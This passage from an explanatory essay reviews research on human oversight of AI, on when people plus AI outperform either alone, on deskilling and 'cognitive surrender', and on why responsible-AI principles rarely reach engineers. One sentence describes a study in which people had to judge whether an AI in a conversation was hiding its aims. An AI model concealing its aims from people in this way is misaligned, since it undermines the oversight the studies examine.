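These accounts differ, but they imply similar conditions for control by the person on the spot. She needs accurate information about the system and the case in front of her, which the operators at Three Mile Island did not have. She also needs time to use it. The Straits Times column notes that military AI can cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, which leaves little room for judgement whatever the procedure requires.

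Competence must include knowing how the system fails. Airlines have learned this over decades, and now teach pilots how the various modes of automation work and fail, and encourage them to fly by hand now and then. Authority granted on paper is easily undermined in practice. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, which may prevent careless overrides but also makes it always less work to agree with the machine. Finally, the person needs a way to intervene that works in the time available and changes the outcome, not just the record of it.

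Even all five together do not guarantee control. Volvo's drivers presumably had brakes, permission to use them and a view of the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want people to be motivated to act as well as able to, and want designers to study when drivers actually take over rather than assume they will.

The officer cannot meet the condition about time if the mortgage program sends out refusals faster than she can read them. But the manager who decided to let them go out unread can find out how often the program is wrong and about whom, has weeks to think about it, and can switch the program off.

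## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

Before deciding whether to switch the program off, the manager could run a trial. Suppose the bank scores lending decisions out of 100. Officers working alone average 70, the program alone gets 85, and officers who can see the program's recommendations average 80. The supplier will say that the program improves the officers' work by ten points, and the manager may reply that the officers make the program's work five points worse. Both are right, because the supplier is comparing the combined result with the officers alone, while the manager is comparing it with the program alone.

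The supplier is measuring human augmentation, a person's gain from working with AI rather than alone. The manager is looking for human-AI synergy, the gain when a person with AI performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Researchers often express each as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it is 10 points, augmentation here is (80 − 70)/10 = +1.0, and synergy is (80 − 85)/10 = −0.5.

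Synergy means that people and AI together do better than either alone, while augmentation means only that they do better than people alone. Which measure matters depends on the alternatives. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that people who talk about the potential of combining humans and AI usually mean synergy, since otherwise they could just use whichever is better. But if law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, an organisation cannot use the AI alone, and augmentation is the more useful measure.

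### The average result

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) in which AI agents do nearly all the work. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, come from a peer-reviewed venue and compare how well people performed a task with and without generative AI. In June 2026 the researchers searched the abstracts in two databases for experiments on people using generative AI and added the studies covered by twelve earlier reviews, for a total of 1,759 records. The agents then followed citations forwards and backwards from every qualifying paper, including those found along the way, which brought the total to 15,495. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another looked for the full texts of those papers and kept 420.

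By 26 October 2026 these 420 papers had supplied 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a score for the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with a *g* of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to −0.20.

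The 2024 meta-analysis, which the three researchers did by hand, found similar results. It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, and gave 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern has held as the technology changed. The confidence intervals for synergy overlap a lot, so the lower recent figure is not good evidence that the problem has got worse.

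The agents may have made mistakes, so Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on another company's model check a further 30. This agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full texts, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers describe their own checks as only a sanity check, and they point out that different models may make similar errors.

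They also list problems that even careful human readers would not have avoided. The pooled figures mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one product. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The synergy figure is based on fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes, and researchers who test the AI alone may be studying different kinds of task from those who do not.

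### When the AI is the stronger one

The averages conceal a big difference between tasks on which people are better and tasks on which the AI is better. In the 2024 meta-analysis, synergy was +0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed them. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy for several tasks:

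| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, but someone who does little better than chance at judging hotel reviews can hardly tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

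In *AutoAnalysis*, likewise, AI improved people's performance by a wide margin where it was stronger than they were, but not where they were stronger. An AI that is much better than its user at a task can help the user a lot, but the user can add less to what the AI would achieve alone. This is why large augmentation and negative synergy often appear together.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly what synergy requires. Assume that whenever the person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. Only disagreements can then make a difference, and synergy occurs if and only if both of these hold:

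- the person rightly overrules the AI more often than she wrongly overrules it;
- the AI rightly changes the person's mind more often than it wrongly changes it.

The pair does better than the AI alone if the first condition holds, and better than the person alone if the second does. The loan officer only just met the first condition, having corrected 50 of the program's wrong decisions and changed 45 right ones to wrong.

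Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Synergy appeared in three, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four the AI was more accurate, by between 3 and 11 percentage points. Adding up the disagreements in those four studies gives these totals:

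| | Clinician followed the AI | Clinician rejected the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician's first answer wrong | 677 | 1,339 |
| AI wrong, clinician's first answer right | 169 | 1,019 |

Clinicians were right to change their minds because of the AI 677 times and wrong to do so 169 times, so it helped them. But they were right to overrule it 1,019 times and wrong to do so 1,339 times, so the AI alone would have done better than the two together.

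Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit reluctance to change a diagnosis better than excessive deference to the AI. The clinicians rejected 86 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct diagnosis, but also 66 per cent of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made them reluctant to abandon it. Most of the seven studies also used a simulated AI, and clinicians might respond differently to a product they know.

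### Three ways to lose the gain

People also do worse in other studies when they reject correct advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so physicians would have done far better by copying its answers.

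People also follow wrong advice. In a mammography experiment described in the same review, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they received incorrect suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI were less careful when reading applications, and performed worse, than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

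*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident. Telling such users to trust the AI more could correct the underweighting but make the loss of effort worse.

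A third reason the gain can be lost is that one side has little to add to the other. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deception. The model got 68.9 per cent right, and the majority vote of a few people got 49.9 per cent. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Even someone who always knew which of the two to believe could therefore have got only about 78 per cent right.

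The researchers had no perfect way to tell whether the person or the model was right, so they passed questions to people when the model's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a study of that size. The model was often about as confident when wrong as when right, and on the deception questions its confidence was no guide to whether it was right. When people saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions that were hardest for it, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have added more on the science questions.

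Even useful information can lead to a worse decision if a person counts it twice. If the loan officer and the program have both used the same payslip, the program's approval is not an independent reason to lend. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. An ideal decision-maker allows for the overlap and always improves on the AI by adding what only she knows. One who ignores the overlap improves on the AI only until it reaches a certain level of ability, after which the AI does better alone. If the person and the AI share nearly all their information, this happens as soon as the AI is better than she is.

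However, a team can achieve synergy even when its human members are weaker than the AI. In the question-answering study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly and the best AI available to them about three quarters, but the teams reached 81.7 per cent. The teams could compare answers from two AIs, and only 7.7 per cent of their final answers differed from both. Evidently, people could contribute even when they could not have answered a question themselves, which is encouraging for anyone who has to supervise a more capable system.

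### Learning when to trust the machine

Most people in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each case). Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

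Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its output. Synergy was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and +0.3 with both. This makes sense because an explanation such as "low score because of irregular income" helps the officer only if she can learn whether the program is usually right when it gives that reason. Without feedback, she can judge only whether the reason sounds plausible.

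The evidence is only suggestive. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, and those that offered feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues reran their analysis with each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effect held each time. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

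In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the newer studies analysed in *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, though Vaccaro and colleagues do not report the same for synergy. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and treat these results as ideas for future experiments.

A bank would also struggle to give its loan officers feedback. Borrowers may take years to default, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An officer could therefore eventually learn which of her approvals were mistakes, but almost nothing about her refusals. The bank could partly make up for this by having her practise on old loans with known outcomes, although these would include only applicants it had approved.

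### Advice designed for the person who gets it

An alternative to training the person is to change the algorithm's advice, as McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) did in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. In their online experiment, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants, who were either good or bad. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

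The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no advice or advice from one of four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Best prediction for applicants other than engineers | 81.6% |
| The same, but silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

The first and third algorithms differed only in their advice on type E. At least half of type E applicants were good, so an algorithm making its own decisions should hire them. But many of the good ones were engineers, whom participants already knew to hire. Most of the other type E applicants were bad, so the third algorithm advised against hiring any type E applicant. Participants often ignored this advice for engineers and benefited from it for the others. The third algorithm was the better adviser, although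 it would have been no better than the first at hiring by itself.

The winning algorithm gave advice on every applicant, and only the content of the advice was designed around the cases in which people were unsure. Forbes India wrongly described it as offering selective recommendations where people were likely to be uncertain or wrong. Giving no advice on some applicants did beat the ordinary prediction, but it did not improve on the winner, and the gap between the top two could be chance. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the last algorithm in the table, making one mistake in 25. McLaughlin and Spiess think that its complexity may have made real participants less accurate.

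This is good evidence that the most accurate algorithm need not be the most helpful. It is weaker evidence about real hiring, because the researchers invented the applicants and so knew exactly what the participants knew. A bank would have to find out what its officers know from records of decisions they made unaided. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if people take advice more readily on cases they handle badly, a designer should train the algorithm on people's mistakes as well as outcomes. For example, if officers reliably recognise forged payslips but misjudge self-employed applicants, the program should concentrate on the self-employed.

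### What this asks of a designer

A designer first has to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most tests leave out the AI alone, which can make a product look successful when the customer would have got better decisions from the AI without the user. Users' impressions can't replace these tests. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

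If the AI is stronger overall, having a person check every output will probably make the results worse, and it may be better to divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their fact-checking experiment was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the rest. Most of the benefit came from this sorting, and they calculate that also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. The method requires an AI whose confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, and GPT-5-mini's often did not.

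Designers can also divide a single case between people and AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations in which people and AI had different sub-tasks did better on both augmentation and synergy. The officer could phone a self-employed applicant to ask about next year's contracts while the program calculates what she can afford to repay. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that the division can go wrong. They had the model split each question into parts and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. This helped with long texts and factual questions but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding its aims, the model produced sub-questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

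In the 2024 meta-analysis, synergy also varied with the kind of task. It was −0.27 when people chose between set options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two figures was significant, although +0.19 was not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that a person can hand to the AI while still supplying the idea, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

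Average accuracy can also be the wrong target. If an officer's overrides add to the total number of mistakes but prevent the most harmful refusals, they lower a synergy score based on accuracy. Whether people should have the final say in such cases is partly a question about authority, which can't be resolved by measuring effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that give each kind of error its own weight, and the designer has to choose those weights before the trial starts.

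The trial also has to last longer than most experiments. Thirty cases in one afternoon cannot show whether officers will learn the program's weaknesses over a year, whether they will stop reading the files once it has been right for months, or what will happen to their ability to judge an application without it. The meta-analyses also leave out work that neither people nor AI could do alone, because the 2024 study required separate scores for people and AI, and the 2026 study required a score for people without AI. Licklider and Engelbart had hoped for combinations that could do such work, but a trial that compares officers with a program on the bank's existing decisions would not find them either.

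## What does relying on AI do to a person's skill and judgement?

Suppose the bank adopts the mortgage program and, two years later, a fault takes it offline for a week. One experienced officer finds she has become slow and unsure when judging applications by herself. A colleague who joined after the program arrived never learned to judge them. A third officer can still judge them, but for two years he has approved whatever the program recommended without opening the files.

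Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. The experienced officer has lost ability and needs practice, while the newcomer never acquired it and needs teaching. The officer who stopped opening files still has the ability but doesn't use it, so neither would help him much. The bank's results would not have revealed any of these problems while the program was running. Research on AI use has a similar gap. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that records of millions of conversations with AI assistants cover what people produce with help, but not what they could do without it.

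### Losing a skill

The most discussed evidence of professionals losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen, and it was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its arrival and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

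A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but one would also expect it if the patients or the workload had changed.

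According to Margondai and colleagues, critics also objected that two other measures did not fall significantly. Only one of these measures supports the objection. The number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which matches the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall at all.

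A Norwegian trial tested more directly whether any loss lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

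| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, there was no clear sign that the gain continued without it. These results are encouraging, but they don't refute the Polish study. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, and since AI had not helped them, they may never have come to depend on it.

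Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, which would also reconcile the results, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the Polish doctors had lost some of their attention rather than their ability, like the officer who stopped opening files. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which is too little to conclude that experienced professionals generally lose their skills.

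### Never acquiring it

The evidence about learners is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned them to different tools. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in a journal in 2025. During maths practice, one group used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

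Compared with the control group, who practised with a textbook, students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better in practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better in practice, but their exam results were not detectably different from the control group's. The tutor therefore seems to have prevented the harm, but there was no sign that it helped students learn more than a textbook did.

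According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, which it got right only 51 per cent of the time. Some may have done badly in the exam because they had copied mistakes, not because they had missed practice. The trial also can't show whether the hints or the teachers' input protected the students with GPT Tutor, which had both.

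More recent evidence from China casts doubt on the idea that a chatbot that made fewer mistakes would do less harm. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and they finished their homework 30 per cent faster, but within six months their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18 and 24 per cent, and the full loss took about two years to appear. The Decoder's *A 26000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* adds that students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 per cent, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 per cent.

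Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in scores among students who adopted AI at different times, without randomly assigning AI use. The comparison removes fixed differences between students, such as ability, but not changes that coincide with adopting AI. For example, a student who is losing interest in school may start using a chatbot for that reason, and may use it more as her interest falls.

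Fan describes results from an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI can easily do. Their unsupervised scores rose and their supervised scores fell. FutureEd reports that the changes appeared only in problems that are easy to outsource and disappeared under supervision. Loss of interest is a poorer explanation for these results, since bored students would presumably neglect the other problems too.

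Some learners gain from AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and they kept an advantage a week later. In an earlier version of the paper, they attribute part of the benefit to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. Fan notes that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain things. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when it was taken away.

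Adults at work show a similar pattern. Fan describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 64 professional programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Within that group, programmers who delegated the work tended to learn less than those who stayed engaged. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's later unaided performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

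People seem to learn from the parts of a task they still do. Guest gives the example of a child who uses a calculator and learns nothing about addition. Fan considers this explanation strong but not established. The experiments assigned people to tools but let them decide how hard to think, so the students who asked for explanations may already have been more able or motivated.

### Ceasing to judge

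A person can retain a skill and still fail to use it when a machine offers an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a limited task, as people do with a calculator. The idea is close to automation bias, but with the emphasis on the person never forming their own judgement.

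Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, many people say the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

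People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not. Those with access were also more confident (77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone), although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

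The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the harm, because many who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. Its wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of anyway, and people without the chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm from the bad advice. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the answer someone gave, so a person who thought hard and was persuaded counts the same as one who did not think at all.

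In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for other participants, and followed its correct answers slightly more often, but they still accepted most of the wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The combination also raised the share of correct answers on a question with no chatbot from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent, so part of the improvement came from better thinking in general.

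A limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate, but had no clear effect on how often they followed the AI's wrong advice. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Each person took part only once, so the experiments do not show whether people who surrender their judgement for months find it harder to recover.

### What protects skill and judgement?

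A designer can ask users for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Psychologists call techniques of this kind cognitive forcing, and Budzyń and colleagues mention them as a topic for future studies. The closest trial that Fan reviews is by Kumar and colleagues, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while the AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. This is strong evidence that people can learn when they do the work and the AI comments on it, but the trial did not test whether answering first preserves a professional's existing skill. Answering first also takes time, and it may make people cling to their first answer, as the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies seem to have done.

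Hints can prevent harm, as GPT Tutor's did, but only if people use them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students assigned to use it alongside Khan Academy's ordinary maths exercises gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This small gain cost about $15 per student and was similar to what students gain from the exercises without the tutor. The typical student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which he made a mistake. Chalkbeat reports that many students sent off-topic messages or tried to get the tutor to give them the answers.

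Hints can also be too vague. In a trial with 329 students that Fan describes, those who got direct feedback had nearly three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who got only prompts to reflect on it. Students who got a mix of the two revised most often. For a bank, hints make sense mainly in training, because an officer who has to work out each answer from a hint loses the time the program was meant to save.

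A simpler measure is to make help slightly harder to get. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people asked the AI for help more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the AI was no longer available. A short delay before the program gives its recommendation might therefore protect some skill, but it would slow down officers who had already thought about the case.

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to keep a skill from fading, though *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers it the most straightforward remedy in principle. The Polish doctors performed 47 per cent of their later colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. If the fall was real, that much practice did not prevent it.

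Practising without AI can also harm patients, because doctors may miss adenomas that AI would have helped them find. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would find an adenoma in about eight fewer of every 100 patients they examine without AI. The difference would be close to zero for doctors like the experienced Norwegians, whom AI did not help. A bank can avoid such harm altogether by having officers practise on old applications.

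### Which skills are worth keeping?

People have given up many skills without regret. Few photographers miss working out the exposure by hand, and an officer who can no longer calculate a monthly repayment on paper has lost very little, because any calculator can do it. Margondai and colleagues note that research on earlier technologies mostly counts against the fear that tools make people less capable. A designer who tried to preserve every skill would make products needlessly slow and tiresome.

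Letting a skill go is reasonable when the tool is reliable and something other than the user's own skill would reveal a mistake, but not when an overseer needs that skill to catch the machine's errors. The loan officer has to judge applications well enough to notice when a recommendation makes no sense. She has to know what information the program lacks and how to get it, for instance by asking a self-employed applicant about next year's contracts. She also has to be able to reach a defensible decision when the program is down or she has stopped it. Bainbridge observed that industrial operators most need their skills in the situations they have practised least, and the same is true of the loan officer.

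It is hard to keep only those skills, because people often learn judgement by doing routine work. Fan cites economists who have modelled how automating entry-level tasks removes the way junior staff pick up unwritten knowledge. A trainee who has never added up an applicant's income from payslips may not recognise an odd one. The bank could reasonably let experienced officers stop doing these sums but require trainees to do them for their first year.

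## Why do the principles often fail to reach engineers?

If the bank wants trainees to judge applications unaided for a year, the mortgage program needs a setting that hides its recommendation from them. Engineers will build that setting only if somebody asks for it. Requirements engineering is the stage of software development when people work out and write down what a system must do. A human-centred principle that nobody raises at this stage is unlikely to affect the product.

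Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, tried to find out which principles do come up. They combined guidelines from Google, Microsoft and Apple with a planning template for machine-learning projects and 12 research papers, and sorted the advice into six areas: users' needs, the model, the data, feedback and user control, explanation and trust, and errors. They then asked 29 practitioners and researchers who had worked on AI systems what kinds of requirements they write, what tools they use, what difficulties they meet and which human-centred practices belong in requirements work.

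Twenty-one of the 29 specified what the AI part of a system should do, and 15 specified its data. Only seven wrote requirements for the AI system's user experience and interface, six wrote ethical requirements, and three wrote no requirements. The human-centred practices they selected similarly emphasised data.

| Practice | Selected by (out of 29) |
|---|---|
| Identify the sources of the data | 21 |
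| Understand what users expect from the system | 20 |
| Explain how the system uses people's information | 19 |
| Find out whether AI is a suitable solution | 12 |
| Reduce bias when selecting data | 10 |
| Explain the AI's limits | 10 |

All the participants said their projects considered data at this stage, but six said theirs ignored feedback and user control. Twelve wrote their requirements in Word and ten in PowerPoint, while only two used DOORS, IBM's requirements management tool. A Word document can hold a good requirement, but it doesn't prompt the writer to state how often the program may be wrong, or which people it may be wrong about. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that such basic tools lead to worse AI systems, though they did not test this.

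The survey is too small to support much. Sixty-five people agreed to take part, but only 29 finished. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, 16 of the 29 described themselves as researchers, and only three had worked in requirements roles. Even if the sample were random, six of 29 people writing ethical requirements would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 10 to 38 per cent. Participants could also tick practices they thought *should* be part of requirements work, so the table mixes these with practices they actually use. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that every practice belongs in requirements work because at least one participant selected each, which is very weak evidence.

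### More awareness, similar obstacles

Much better evidence now comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" broadly covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar values. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never heard of the tools researchers showed them. Since 2023, many have been using such tools and adapting them to their own work, and some say Google's guidebook revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked.

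The obstacles have changed less. More than 100 of the 161 papers report that the available guidance and tools are too abstract for real projects, and more than 120 report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. These counts do not measure how many companies have each problem. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and people who volunteer to talk about responsible AI may be unusually aware of the obstacles. Only two papers included controlled experiments, so the review cannot establish which obstacle matters most.

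Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed people who had not chosen to work on responsible AI. They spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, workflows and training for responsible AI. In the project meetings they attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed the part that helped with her immediate task. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. Another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The study covers a single organisation and relies on notes because the researchers could not record, but it shows how a company can introduce the right documents without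 changing the product it builds.

People resist some principles more than others. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) reports on interviews about a guideline for teams that build software in short, repeated cycles. Practitioners readily accepted human oversight and regular risk checks, which resembled their existing practices. They objected more to having to produce new documentation themselves.

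### Where the principles get lost

"The program must be fair" states a value but sets no threshold. An engineer can check that a program returns a score within two seconds by timing it, but has no such test for whether the program is fair enough. Software toolkits offer measures of fairness but do not settle which one to use. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues describe, many practitioners applied every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify their model with the ones they picked. Suppose a toolkit has ten measures and an unfair program has an even chance of passing each. If the results were independent, the program's chance of passing at least one would be 1,023 in 1,024. Real measures are related, so the chance would be lower, but anyone who can choose the measure after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding one that makes the program look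 fair.

Much of the published guidance also concerns decisions that come late. By the time a designer considers how to display a recommendation, the team has chosen what the program predicts, which past loans it learns from and what counts as success. Microsoft's guidelines are mostly about the screen, and following them cannot make up for training data with very few self-employed borrowers. Google's guidebook is better in this respect because it begins with whether AI suits the task and then covers the data. But Ahmad and colleagues found that none of the company guidelines specified how to choose a model. According to Deng and colleagues, companies also usually consult users after finishing the core features. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), which surveyed and interviewed commercial practitioners, found disconnects between guidance and practice as well.

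Early choices are easy to overlook because they seem purely technical. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, a field where many people have a strong moral purpose. Some features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. The choice of features for a system that searches for victims online can therefore determine who comes under surveillance, even though it looks like a question about data.

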